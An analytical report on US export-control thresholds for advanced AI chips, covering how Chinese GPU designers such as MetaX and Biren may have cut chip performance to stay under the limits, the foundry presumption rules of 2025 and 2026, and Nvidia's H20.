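TechNode's *Chinese GPU firm MetaX plans to lay off 200 employees* (2025) describes the C500 as a rival to Nvidia's A100 and gives its speed as 15 teraflops at 32 bits, compared with 19.5 for the A100. Both figures are for ordinary arithmetic, whereas the US tests use a chip's highest score, which for an AI chip almost always comes from its matrix units.

The A100's matrix units run at 312 teraflops at 16 bits, 16 times its 32-bit speed. If the C500 has the same ratio, its 16-bit speed is 240 teraflops:

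240 × 16 = 3,840

This is only an estimate, since the ratio varies between designs. But the C500 would need a ratio of 20 to reach a score of 4,800, so it probably fell below the processing limit in the 2022 test. In that case it did not need a licence, however fast its links were, because a chip had to reach both limits to need one. Each C500 has seven ports for MetaXLink, the company's own connection between GPUs, and MetaX claims that the link matches the bandwidth of Nvidia's H200, an updated H100. If the claim applies to the C500, the chip had fast links and arithmetic slow enough to stay below the limit, the reverse of the BR100.

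Under the 2023 test, by contrast, the C500, with a TPP of 3,840, would need a full licence if its die were smaller than about 649 square millimetres and a notification if it were larger. To avoid both, it would need more than 2,400 square millimetres of silicon, about three times the area of the A100. This may explain why MetaX reportedly sent TSMC a weaker design in late 2023 and not in 2022.

A slight slowdown might have moved the chip from the licence tier to the notification tier, but only a chip outside ECCN 3A090 was sure to spare MetaX a licence for the design file as well. The necessary cut depends on the size of the die:

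| Die area (mm²) | TPP must be below | Cut from 3,840 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,600 | 58% |
| 600 | 1,920 | 50% |
| 700 | 2,240 | 42% |
| 800 | 2,400 | 38% |

On these assumptions, a C280 that needed no licence would have run at roughly 40 to 60% of the C500's speed. In 2022, Biren had cut its published bandwidth by a tenth without reducing arithmetic performance.

MetaX had less than eleven weeks between the new rule and the end of the year, far too little time to design a GPU. The C280 was therefore almost certainly a version of the C500, perhaps with some compute units removed or permanently disabled. Reducing performance in the design would have been safer than slowing finished chips during packaging, since CSET warns that a bare die can score higher than the packaged product.

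### What MetaX sold afterwards

The product tables in MetaX's prospectus do not include the C280. They list the C500, a later C550 and the planned C600 for training and general computing, three N-series products for running trained models, and a graphics line. The product table in a March 2026 company disclosure, MetaX (2026), still begins with the C500 series.

MetaX may have abandoned the C280 or sold it under another name, possibly as the N260. The N260 has the same processor architecture as the C500 and the same 64 gigabytes of memory, but MetaX sells it only for running trained models. If the N260 was the downgraded chip, it earned MetaX little. The whole N series brought in 3.5 million yuan in 2024, about 0.5% of revenue, and another 4 million in the first quarter of 2025.

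The C series did far better. Sales of its cards and servers rose from 15 million yuan in 2023 to 722 million in 2024. According to Caixin Global's *Chinese GPU Maker MetaX Doubles Revenue Amid Push for Domestic Chips* (2026), MetaX's total revenue then more than doubled to 1.6 billion yuan in 2025, with the C500 as a main source of growth. The C500 became MetaX's best seller even though it had supposedly run out in early 2024 and MetaX could no longer order it from TSMC at full speed without a licence.

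Old stock is unlikely to explain all of this, because MetaX's purchases suggest that new wafers kept arriving. Its prospectus identifies the most sensitive suppliers only by letter. Company D sold it wafers and processing worth 57 million yuan in 2023 and 398 million in 2024. In the first quarter of 2025, Company D dropped out of the five largest suppliers, and another wafer supplier, Company C, appeared among them with sales of 15 million yuan.

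If D was TSMC or another foreign foundry, the chips it made in 2024 should have been below the limits, and MetaX may have been selling a reduced design under the C500 name. D's disappearance in early 2025, when foreign foundries faced stricter rules, fits this explanation. But D could also be a Chinese foundry, in which case MetaX had much less reason to slow the chip. The drop in purchases may not help identify D, since MetaX was building up stocks in 2024 because of the political situation and might have needed fewer wafers the next quarter.

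Enflame launched its third-generation chip, the S60, in 2024. TrendForce, citing EE Times China, reported that the company had shipped 70,000 of them. No source identifies the S60 as the downgraded chip in the Reuters report. Its launch date would fit a design that reached TSMC in late 2023, but a third-generation product would have been due around then without any change in US rules. If the S60 is that chip, it is probably the biggest commercial success of these redesigns. MetaX, by comparison, had sold just over 25,000 GPUs of all kinds by March 2025.

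### Telling a redesign from a coincidence

A chip may be slow because its designer lacked money or experience, or wanted a cheaper product, so low performance alone is not evidence that the company designed it to stay under the threshold. Four kinds of evidence can help distinguish these explanations, though some are much stronger than others.

The best evidence that the export rules shaped a chip's design is a faster earlier version of the same product. Biren published a figure of 640 GB/s in August 2022 and 576 GB/s after the October rule, and the law was the only obvious change in between. Nvidia's A100 and A800 are an even clearer example, because Nvidia sold both and publicly confirmed that the A800 met the government's test. For the C280, the earlier version is known but the later one is not, so outsiders can't check how close the later version came to the limit.

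A score just below the limit doesn't necessarily mean that a company designed its chip around the rule. US officials apparently based both thresholds on the A100, which Chinese companies were also trying to match. A company that fell slightly short of the A100 would score just under 4,800 even if it had never considered the rule. The C500's estimated score, 20% below the limit, may be an example.

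An eight-GPU server with an all-to-all layout requires seven links per GPU, so the C500's seven links don't show that MetaX copied Biren's cut from eight to seven. If the C500 really scored below 4,800, the bandwidth limit was no reason for MetaX to leave out an eighth.

Timing is mainly useful for ruling out explanations. MetaX says a chip takes two to three years to go from design to mass production, so one begun from scratch in response to the October 2022 rule would have reached customers in late 2024 at the earliest. The company's first chip, the N100, took 15 months to get from a foundry trial run in January 2022 to mass production. The C500 was already working in June 2023, so MetaX must have settled its basic architecture before there was any threshold, although it could still have adjusted the clock speed or the number of active units.

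The same calculation for the October 2023 rule gives a date between late 2025 and late 2026. Long before then, TSMC had warned some Chinese customers that it would stop making their most advanced designs. A company that designed a large, slow GPU to fit the density limits would have finished it after TSMC had stopped taking such orders. This is probably why every reported redesign is a cut-down version of an existing chip rather than a new chip planned around the limits.

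Altering Alibaba's 5-nanometre chip would reportedly have cost more than $10 million, whereas MetaX budgeted 1.37 billion yuan (roughly $190 million) for its second-generation GPU. Few companies would spend $190 million on a chip whose main selling point was that it met a legal limit Washington had already changed once.

The Chinese designers have said very little that would settle the question of intent. Neither Biren nor Alibaba's T-Head publicly described a redesign, and MetaX's product tables do not list arithmetic speeds. The rule relies partly on what a manufacturer advertises, so without an advertised speed, outsiders cannot calculate how a chip compares with the thresholds.

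The table applies these criteria to the main Chinese chips. Dashes mark missing figures. The table has no column for density, which the 2023 test requires, because none of the chips has a confirmed die area.

| Chip | Key date | Foundry | TPP | Could a slower version go to TSMC after October 2023? | Evidence of designing to a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biren BR106 | On sale from 2023 | Unconfirmed | 8,192 if it uses the BR104's die | No, company listed | None |
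| MetaX C500 | Production from February 2024 | Unconfirmed | About 3,840 (estimate) | Yes | Weak, possibly a coincidence |
| MetaX C280 | Design submitted in late 2023 | TSMC (reported) | – | Yes | Fairly strong: two unnamed people and a faster predecessor |
| Enflame, unnamed chip | Design submitted in late 2023 | TSMC (reported) | – | Yes | Moderate: two unnamed people |
| Alibaba 5-nanometre chip | Redesign reported in November 2022 | Unconfirmed | – | Yes | Moderate: one unnamed person |
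| Iluvatar CoreX Tiangai series | – | Unconfirmed | – | Yes | None reported |
| Moore Threads S4000 | – | Unconfirmed | – | No, company listed | None reported |
| Cambricon MLU590 | – | Unconfirmed | – | No, under US restrictions since late 2022 | None reported |
| MetaX C600 | Trial run from October 2024 | Chinese supply chain | – | Not needed | None |

Only two of these chips have enough data for even a rough legal result. The C500 would not have needed a licence under the 2022 test, but would have needed at least a notification under the 2023 test. If the BR106 matched the BR104's speed, it would need a full licence under the 2023 test. It would have needed one under the 2022 test only if its links had also reached 600 GB/s.

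Iluvatar CoreX had the same incentive as MetaX to stay below the thresholds, because it was also off the Entity List, but there is no comparable report about its chips. Moore Threads had this incentive only until October 2023. After that, staying below the limits no longer helped it get chips made at TSMC, so if its S4000 card scored just under one of the 2023 limits, that would be a reason to doubt that similar scores on other companies' chips were a response to the limits.

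### Chips made in China

Chips from Chinese foundries show what designers do when the threshold matters less. US law probably still covers a chip above the threshold, but a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips already faces limits on buying American goods, so it has less to lose than TSMC by making one. The US government also can't easily inspect the plant's orders.

Manufacturing capacity is the constraint there. Two of the four people who spoke to Reuters said that only one Chinese foundry, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp (SMIC), could produce very advanced GPUs in large volumes, and that it had until recently reserved that capacity for Huawei. Three of the four said that SMIC agreed in 2024 to give a limited share to designers that US sanctions had cut off from foreign foundries.

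One of these was Cambricon, an AI chip designer that came under US restrictions in late 2022 and told analysts the next year that it was having trouble with supply. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2025 was 1.11 billion yuan, almost as much as the 1.17 billion for all of 2024. The increase is consistent with SMIC having started to deliver, although demand for Chinese chips was also rising fast. According to market data in MetaX's prospectus, Chinese brands had about 30% of the country's AI chip market in 2024, up from 15% a year earlier.

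Huawei's Ascend 910B, which was not cut down to fit the US limits, can be compared with Nvidia's H20, which was cut down for the Chinese market under the 2023 rule. TSMC made Huawei's earlier Ascend 910, and Chinese media report that SMIC makes the 910B. A Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times put the H20's performance at only about half that of the 910B. Yet in mid-2024 a server with eight H20s cost 1.1 to 1.3 million yuan, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 million for one with eight 910Bs. If the commentator was right, H20 buyers gave up half the performance for a discount of around 15%, so they must have valued something else in the chip, such as its memory or Nvidia's software.

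MetaX moved towards Chinese manufacturing soon after it reportedly sent TSMC the weaker design, which was at best a way to keep selling GPUs until its Chinese-made chips were ready. It began the C600 project in February 2024, according to TrendForce, and won government funding that May for a training chip to be made in China. Because the C600's architecture builds on the C500's, MetaX was able to send it to the foundry for a trial run in October 2024, only eight months after the project began. Caixin Global expects the C600 in 2026 and a further all-Chinese chip, the C700, by 2027.

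There is little sign that the newer chips were designed to stay within the old limits. MetaX advertises the C550 as having a higher computing density than the C500. Higher performance per square millimetre would make a chip more likely to be restricted under the 2023 test, but MetaX does not define "computing density" and may mean something else. If the C500 has a TPP of 3,840, a successor needs to be only 25% faster to reach 4,800. The C600 adds 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which does not necessarily raise its TPP but suits the way companies such as DeepSeek now train their models.

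Biren's BR166 combines two BR106 dies. Each die would have to score less than 2,400, under half as much as an A100, to keep the package below the 4,800 performance threshold. Joining them also brought no legal advantage under the 2023 test. Pairing dies makes more sense for a company whose main difficulty is manufacturing yield than for one trying to stay under the thresholds.

MetaX likewise tells investors that US policy restricts its access to advanced foundries and high-bandwidth memory, and that designing its own processor cores helps it make up for the performance it loses on older manufacturing processes. Taipei Times (2025) also identifies reliance on outside foundries as a weak point, and quotes the company's warning that supplier shortages or trade restrictions could materially impair deliveries. These pressures also affect performance, but they have no fixed cut-off, so a designer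 on an older process gains nothing by staying just below the 4,800 threshold and instead gets the best performance that the silicon, power and yield allow.

Memory may now be the tightest of these limits. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) identifies HBM as the bottleneck in Huawei's production of Ascend chips. MetaX made 46% of its purchases from a single HBM supplier in the first quarter of 2025, up from 30% in 2024. The company had also paid for wafers, memory and other materials far in advance. These prepayments reached 1.1 billion yuan in March 2025, and MetaX warned that it might lose money if the goods never arrived.

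The C600 will add to that dependence. MetaX says the chip has a Chinese supply chain, but it is designed to use HBM3E, an advanced generation of HBM, and the company acknowledges that the memory it uses has come mainly from foreign manufacturers. The United States extended its controls to HBM in December 2024. Each C600 needs 144 gigabytes of HBM, more than twice the C500's 64, and HBM is the component MetaX has the most trouble buying.

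## What a foundry can check, and the move to presumptions

When MetaX and Enflame reportedly brought TSMC weaker designs in late 2023, TSMC could not directly check their performance. A foundry works from a layout file, which gives the shape and position of every feature on each layer of a chip. The US limits apply to the chip's speed, which the layout alone does not determine. According to CSET, foundries lack the technology to screen incoming files for total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, so they rely mainly on customers to report both accurately.

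BIS first responded by asking foundries to check certain large designs more closely. By November 2026 it required them to treat every advanced logic chip from a Chinese designer as controlled.

### What the layout shows

Take a hypothetical die of 250 square millimetres, made on a 7-nanometre process, with 32,768 units that each do one 16-bit multiply-accumulate per clock cycle. At 1 gigahertz it does 32.8 trillion of them per second, which gives:

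- TPP = 2 × 32.8 × 16 = about 1,049
- performance density = 1,049 ÷ 250 = 4.2

The TPP is about a third below 1,600, the lowest limit in the 2023 test, so the chip needs neither a licence nor a notification under ECCN 3A090. At 1.6 gigahertz, however, a die with the same layout has a TPP of 1,678 and a density of 6.7, and a data-centre chip with those figures needs a full licence.

The designer sets the clock speed through the chip's firmware and power supply after the foundry has finished, and can change it later. The number of working units can also change, since a die with 65,536 units might go on sale with half of them permanently disabled. The foundry would have to take the customer's word for that unless it did the final testing itself.

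Other properties are harder to misstate. The foundry knows which process it is using, and it needs the die's area to fit copies onto a wafer. It can estimate the number of transistors from the area or count them with software. A die meant for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also has a distinctive interface, with thousands of tiny contacts for each memory stack. But only the company that packages the chip can confirm that the memory is present and how many dies share the package. The layout does not show who will use the chip.

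BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds that a customer's contract may forbid the foundry to analyse confidential material such as the design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. BIS concluded that the controls would work better if they used measures that manufacturers could verify, namely process generation and transistor count.

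### The 50-billion-transistor red flag

BIS had already used a transistor count in October 2023, in guidance it issued with the new performance test. The guidance lists "red flags", warning signs that a company must investigate before going ahead with a sale. Red Flag 19 covered any chip, circuit board or computer with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, whatever the customer said about its performance. The foundry could question the customer or study the product more closely. If doubts remained, it was supposed to ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence.

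CSET thought this had probably made evasion much harder for Chinese designers, partly because companies often do more than the rules require to be sure they comply. But the red flag did not apply to orders for chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors, and a chip could exceed the performance limits with far fewer than that.

Biren's BR100 shows how large the gap was. It has 77 billion transistors, 1,074 square millimetres of silicon and a TPP of 16,384. The table scales those figures down to smaller chips with the same kind of silicon. The results are rough because connections take up a larger share of a small die.

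| Transistors | Area (mm²) | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 billion | 105 | 1,600 |
| 10 billion | 139 | 2,128 |
| 30 billion | 418 | 6,383 |
| 50 billion | 697 | 10,639 |

All four have a performance density of 15.3, so each would need a full licence if it were a data-centre chip. A designer using similar silicon could reach more than twice the TPP limit of 4,800 without raising the red flag. The BR104's single die has about 38.5 billion transistors and a TPP of 8,192. Biren was on the Entity List by then, but an unlisted company could have taken a similar die to TSMC and understated its speed, and the die would have stayed under the flag's threshold of 50 billion transistors. A larger chip could also avoid the flag if it used ordinary memory instead of HBM.

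Packaging created another gap. BIS described a customer who orders a die with just under 50 billion transistors and then has an outside packaging company build it into a product that exceeds the performance limits. A foundry that didn't know about the packaging would see no red flag in the order.

### A TSMC die in a Huawei processor

In 2024, TSMC told US authorities that it had made a processor found in an Ascend 910B, Huawei's AI chip. Capacity's *US orders TSMC to halt shipments of 7nm AI chips to China* cites Reuters for this. Chinese media had attributed the 910B to SMIC, but the discovery suggests that at least some of the silicon came from Taiwan. Huawei was on the Entity List, so TSMC could not supply it without a licence.

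The Commerce Department then wrote to TSMC and barred it from shipping certain advanced 7-nanometre designs to Chinese customers. TSMC stopped those shipments, which fits the separate report that it warned Alibaba and others of a halt in November 2024. Iluvatar CoreX's packaging trouble began the same month, although the dates alone don't show a connection.

An order by letter can take effect quickly, but it binds only the company that receives it. Outsiders could not read its terms, so a Chinese designer had no published number to design to. The order probably also covered some chips that were, according to their designers, below the 2023 limits, because chips above those limits already needed a licence.

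The Huawei case was as much a failure to identify the buyer as a failure to measure a chip. If the foundry does not know that a die is going to a listed company, even an accurate TPP will not help. BIS wrote in January 2025 that it had seen persistent efforts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. That month it added 16 more organisations to the Entity List, 14 listed under China and two under Singapore.

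### The presumption of January 2025

BIS then reversed the burden of proof. From 31 January 2025, a foundry or outside packaging company shipping an advanced logic chip had to presume that the chip belonged in 3A090.a, the full-licence tier, and that its designer meant it for data centres. "Advanced" meant any logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or with non-planar transistors, so the presumption covered phone processors as well as GPUs.

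The presumption about data centres rules out the notification exception, so a foundry that cannot overcome the presumption needs a full licence.

The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies, so a designer still classifies its chip by actual performance. The hypothetical 250-square-millimetre chip could therefore be uncontrolled when its designer sent the layout to Taiwan, but presumed controlled when TSMC wanted to ship it back.

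A foundry could overcome the presumption in three ways:

1. An "approved" or "authorized" designer provides a datasheet or other statement of the chip's TPP and performance density, which shows that it is not in 3A090.a.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and any country under a US arms embargo, and attests that the transistor count of the finished package is below a limit.
3. A packaging company on a BIS list packages the chip and gives the same attestation.

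The limit is 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no higher figure for 2028. Another paragraph seems to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it requires foundries to presume a chip is controlled if its transistor count is *below* the limit, although BIS explains the rule the opposite way.

The transistor count covers all the advanced logic dies in the package, so splitting a processor into smaller dies does not reduce it. The quick way to calculate it is to multiply the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. This usually overstates the count, so a chip that passes is safely under the limit. In doubtful cases, the company can instead use design software to estimate the count from the layout file.

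If a process can fit 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, the 250-square-millimetre die counts as having 22.5 billion and passes. A 400-square-millimetre die counts as having 36 billion and fails by this measure, but if its circuits are only as dense as the BR100's, the software will count about 28.7 billion and the die will pass.

BIS argued that a chip under the transistor limit was very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip. The BR100's figures suggest otherwise. At the same performance per transistor, a chip with 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 6,400. An attestation overcomes the presumption, but a foundry that knew the chip's real TPP would still need a licence. The transistor count is easier to verify than TPP but a much less accurate guide to what the chip can do.

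### Approved and authorized designers

"Approved" designers are companies that US agencies have vetted and placed on a list. The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Taiwan's MediaTek. To join the list, a company must describe its ownership, its advanced chips and their uses, and agree to inspections by US officials.

"Authorized" status was temporary, for designers that had not yet gone through this process. The designer had to be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country from one of two BIS country groups, which are made up mostly of US allies. It also had to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS every quarter, including its products, the quantities sold and a vetting form. The form covers, for example, whether the order is too large for the company's size, whether the customer is paying more than the market price, and whether a freight forwarder is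 the final destination.

This status was originally open to all eligible designers until 13 April 2026. After that, they would have to apply for approval and would keep it for only 180 days after applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026, to give companies more time to apply and officials more time to process applications.

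Neither status is open to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. BIS reasoned that such companies might face heavy pressure to obtain restricted chips by giving foundries false information. Since 2022, exporters had classified chips by the figures the chips' manufacturers published, but a foundry could no longer rely on a Chinese designer's figures alone, even if they were accurate.

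The other two routes stayed open to Chinese designers in 2025 if their chips had fewer than 30 billion transistors and were packaged by TSMC or a listed packaging company. The list had 24 companies, including TSMC, Samsung and the large packaging companies ASE and Amkor. A Chinese designer that sent bare dies to an unlisted packager in China could not use either route.

A designer could therefore still keep access to TSMC by lowering a chip's specifications, but had to limit its size as well as its speed. This ruled out some of the large, slow chips that the 2023 density limit had left uncontrolled. At the BR100's transistor density, a die large enough for a TPP just under 2,400 would hold about 54 billion transistors. A die with 30 billion transistors at the same density would measure about 418 square millimetres, and the chip would have to stay below a TPP of 1,600 to avoid needing either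 a licence or a notification. A designer could avoid this constraint by using an older, less dense non-planar process.

### The November 2026 rule

An interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026 removes most of the remaining leeway. It mainly covers data centres abroad that supply computing power to Chinese companies, but it also changes the presumption for foundries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the rule gives designers in places where advanced AI chips need a licence fewer ways to overcome the presumption. The stated purpose is to let the US government oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries.

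The change removes the two routes that depend on counting transistors. Neither the foundry's own check nor a listed packager's check now counts if the designer or its ultimate parent is in an affected country, according to the Korean trade press report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). The affected countries include China, Russia and others in the three country groups that already needed licences, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS added because it saw a higher risk of diversion there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also describes the change as depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

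The intended targets are reportedly Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia. They could divide an AI processor into chips below the transistor limit and have them made in South Korea or Taiwan. A foundry could count the transistors in such an order correctly and still help a restricted buyer.

Designers in the affected countries must now be approved or authorized. A Singaporean company can apply for approval, but a Chinese company cannot, so Chinese designers have no way left to overcome the presumption. They can no longer keep licence-free access to TSMC's advanced processes by slowing a chip's clock, disabling units, removing links or using fewer transistors.

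The company could ask for an older process with flat transistors, which the presumption does not cover, or go to a Chinese foundry such as SMIC. TSMC could also apply for a licence to ship the chip, but the application would normally face a presumption of denial, because the case-by-case review in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) does not cover exports from Taiwan. BIS might be more lenient with a chip that is controlled only by presumption, but a designer cannot rely on that when planning a product.

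### One design on three dates

The hypothetical 250-square-millimetre chip shows how much the foundry's task has changed. Suppose a Chinese company that is not on the Entity List designed it, and TSMC packages it in Taiwan. The chip uses ordinary memory, runs at 1 gigahertz and has about 18 billion transistors.

In December 2023, under the new performance test, TSMC would have looked at the customer's stated TPP of 1,049 and density of 4.2. Neither the transfer of the layout file nor that of the finished chips would have needed a licence. The design would not have raised Red Flag 19, because it had too few transistors and no HBM. The result would have been the same earlier that year under the 2022 test.

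In mid-2025, TSMC would have had to start by presuming that the chip was controlled, regardless of the customer's datasheet. But it could have multiplied the die's area by the transistor density of its process to get 22.5 billion transistors, attested that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion, and shipped it without a licence. If the designer had insisted on using an unlisted packaging company in China, TSMC would have needed a licence for the same die.

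In December 2026, TSMC can still do that calculation, but it must now treat the chip as a data-centre processor in the full-licence tier whatever the result, because the designer's headquarters is in China.

| | December 2023 | Mid-2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding fact | Stated TPP and density | Transistors in the finished package | Designer's headquarters |
| This chip | 1,049 and 4.2 | At most 22.5 billion | China |
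| Does TSMC need a licence to ship it to China? | No | No | Yes |
| Would a slower clock change the answer? | No, already below the limits | No | No |

On the first two dates, the designer could have raised the clock to 1.6 gigahertz after delivery, which would have put the chip above the limits. TSMC could not have prevented this by checking the layout or counting transistors. The current rule stops this evasion, but it also stops an honest designer whose chip will never run faster than 1 gigahertz.

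### Objections from the industry

Manufacturers began to object well before the latest change. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents companies accounting for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. It argued that these chips were far below the 30 billion limit and unlikely to be used for training AI (SIA 2025). The second point is plausible, but the exemption would have covered some controlled chips, because silicon like the BR100's reaches the full-licence tier at about 7.5 billion transistors. SIA also offered a narrower exemption that would not cover chips with HBM or an equivalent, such as direct connections between dies.

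SIA also raised concerns about prototypes. Foundries often put designs from several customers on one wafer to share the cost, and each customer may receive only a few hundred dies. SIA wrote that the rule substantially burdened every such order, even though the quantities were too small to support AI applications. It asked for an exemption or, if not, an allowance of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per end user in each shared run. It also wanted BIS to exempt the test chips that foundries make to check their own processes.

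SIA objected to the order of events in the third route. If the designer was neither approved nor authorized, the foundry needed the packaging company's attestation before it could send over the wafers, so the packager had to attest before it had a finished chip to examine. SIA argued that the packager could attest only to the planned package, and that even this depended on technical details from the foundry. BIS had said the two companies could verify the transistor count by communicating with each other. They could reasonably confirm a plan that way, but not what the packager would eventually build.

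Even the transistor count was ambiguous, because chip layouts contain "dummy" transistors, which have no function in the circuit but keep the surface flat during manufacturing. SIA asked BIS to exclude them. The rule required companies using design software to count both "active and passive" transistors, but did not specify whether dummies were passive. For a chip with close to 30 billion transistors, counting the dummies could determine whether it needed a licence.

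When BIS issued the 2025 rule, it defended it by saying that commenters had repeatedly asked for clearer guidance on how to check a chip, and that the rule gave foundries objective, "bright-line" tests. BIS assigned most of the reporting to the few foundries that can make advanced chips, which it considered better able to provide the information than their many customers. Most designers could also continue working without a licence, because the countries eligible for authorized status accounted for the vast majority of the foundries' revenue.

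BIS expected only 375 more licence applications a year. At its standard estimate of 29.4 minutes each, that is about 184 hours of paperwork for the whole industry. This figure excludes the cost of delayed orders and of customers that foundries turn away to avoid the trouble of a licence. It also predates the November 2026 rule, which requires licences for far more designs.

The newer rule mostly burdens companies that had relied on the transistor count. 이 reports that these were mainly small and medium-sized designers without approved status, and that the change could also hurt South Korean manufacturers. Six of the listed packaging companies, including Samsung, are Korean, and their attestations no longer help customers in the affected countries. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force.

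## Do thresholds work when companies design to them?

The November 2026 rule means that slowing an advanced chip no longer gives a Chinese designer licence-free access to TSMC. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still uses numerical limits to decide what Nvidia may sell to China, and now to decide how much computing power foreign data centres may provide to Chinese companies. The case for such limits depends on five claims:

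1. The number tracks the capability that worries the government.
2. Officials, sellers and foundries can check it.
3. A designer cannot lower it cheaply and keep the capability.
4. A buyer cannot make up for weaker chips by using more of them.
5. Officials can revise the limit faster than companies can redesign their chips.

Biren cut its chip from eight interconnect links to seven without losing any arithmetic speed, which is strong evidence against the interconnect limit on the third claim. Nvidia's H20 is harder to judge. Nvidia gave up most of the chip's arithmetic speed to stay below the 2023 limits, but the H20 was still good enough that Washington restricted it.

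### What Nvidia removed from the H20 and what it kept

The H20 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Its published speed of 148 teraflops at 16 bits gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, 85% below the H100's 15,832. The H100's TPP and density imply a die of about 814 square millimetres, and on a die that size the H20's density is 2.9. A chip with a density below 3.2 stays outside ECCN 3A090 until its TPP reaches 2,400, and the H20's TPP is 1.3% below that limit.

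The 2023 test does not limit memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 server module (4,000 GB/s compared with 3,350) and more of it (96 GB compared with 80). Memory speed and capacity matter most in decoding, the stage when a model generates its output token by token. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, argue that mainstream GPUs have far more computing power than decoding needs and too little memory.

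Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, or 70 GB in all. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read all of them from memory:

- H20: 70 ÷ 4,000 = 17.5 milliseconds, or 57 tokens per second
- H100: 70 ÷ 3,350 = 20.9 milliseconds, or 48 tokens per second

The arithmetic takes the H20 less than half a millisecond, so its slow compute units hardly matter. The 19% advantage is close to what ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* reports, a peak token rate 20% higher than the H100's when the chip handles few requests at a time.

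The H20's advantage disappears with more users because each user adds arithmetic, even though one pass through memory can serve every user's next token. At about 44 users, the H20 needs 20.9 milliseconds for arithmetic alone and has lost its lead. At 100 users it needs 47 milliseconds, while the H100 still needs about 21. These figures ignore the memory that each conversation takes up. The H20 is also much slower at reading long prompts and at training, where arithmetic speed matters more.

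TPP is a fair guide to how well chips train models, but it can rank them in the wrong order by how well they run models, or give the same score to chips that perform differently. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that the H100 and the later H200 contain the same logic die. The H200 has the same TPP but is better at running models because it has six stacks of newer high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of five older ones.

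The old interconnect limit had a better rationale than its results suggest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that large training runs link thousands of chips, while a finished model can run efficiently on groups of a few dozen to a few hundred, with very little traffic between groups. Limiting the network between groups could therefore hinder training without hindering ordinary use. But BIS measured the bandwidth of each chip. DeepSeek's H800s had slower links inside each server but a normal network between servers, so the 2022 test did little to limit traffic between groups.

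### More chips in place of better ones

It takes 6.7 H20s to match the total processing performance (TPP) of one H100. That is a real penalty, but Chinese companies were ready to buy enough H20s to make up for it. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* put pending orders at more than 1.3 million chips, worth over $16 billion. Their combined TPP would equal that of about 194,000 H100s. At roughly $12,300 per H20, a buyer would pay about $82,000 to match the TPP of one H100, before counting the extra servers, electricity and networking.

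The density limit did nothing to prevent this substitution, because the H20 is a large die that Nvidia slowed down.

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) offers the best evidence that chips designed to the thresholds can train a competitive model. Tencent released the large language model Hunyuan-Large in November 2024 and stated on the project page that it had trained the model on H20s. Gupta and colleagues examined the training script, which used servers with eight GPUs each and fast direct transfers between servers. This establishes which chip Tencent used, but not how many it needed or what the run would have cost on H100s. The paper also puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance. That can't be right for arithmetic, which the H20 does at less than a sixth of the H100's speed.

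BIS separately controlled chips bound for Chinese supercomputers, whatever the chips' individual scores. The Institute for Progress judged that Tencent's H20 facility very likely violated this control. If so, the law already covered the pooling of weaker chips, and the difficulty was finding out what happened inside a data centre in China.

### The H20 and H200 from 2024 to 2026

BIS's December 2024 controls on HBM were based on memory bandwidth per unit of area. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* explains that they excluded memory already packaged with a processor. A Chinese company could not freely buy the memory stacks but could buy an H20 with the stacks attached. In a letter to the commerce secretary that the Senate Banking Committee published in April 2025, lawmakers complained that the previous administration had failed to finish the job.

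The government closed this route the same month. It notified Nvidia on 9 April, according to TrendForce, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China*, the licence requirement covered the H20 and its equivalents, and also applied to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there.

The thresholds became public through Intel, which told Chinese customers that a chip now needed a licence if it met any of three. investingLive, relaying Reuters' summary of a Financial Times report, lists them as 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of input and output bandwidth, and 1,700 GB/s for the two combined.

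The memory limit would be much harder to meet without losing much useful performance than the old interconnect limit. Nvidia would have to cut the H20's memory bandwidth by 65% to meet it. In the example above, one user would then get about 20 tokens per second instead of 57, so the cut would directly reduce the capability that the limit was meant to restrict. With 1,640 GB/s of memory bandwidth, a BR100 would exceed the memory limit however many links Biren removed, while the single-die BR104 would stay below all three limits.

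Officials soon loosened the policy. By August 2025, the Trump administration had agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue, a deal discussed in TBPN Digest's *Aaron Ginn* (2025). According to the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, officials had approved only limited exports by the end of the year.

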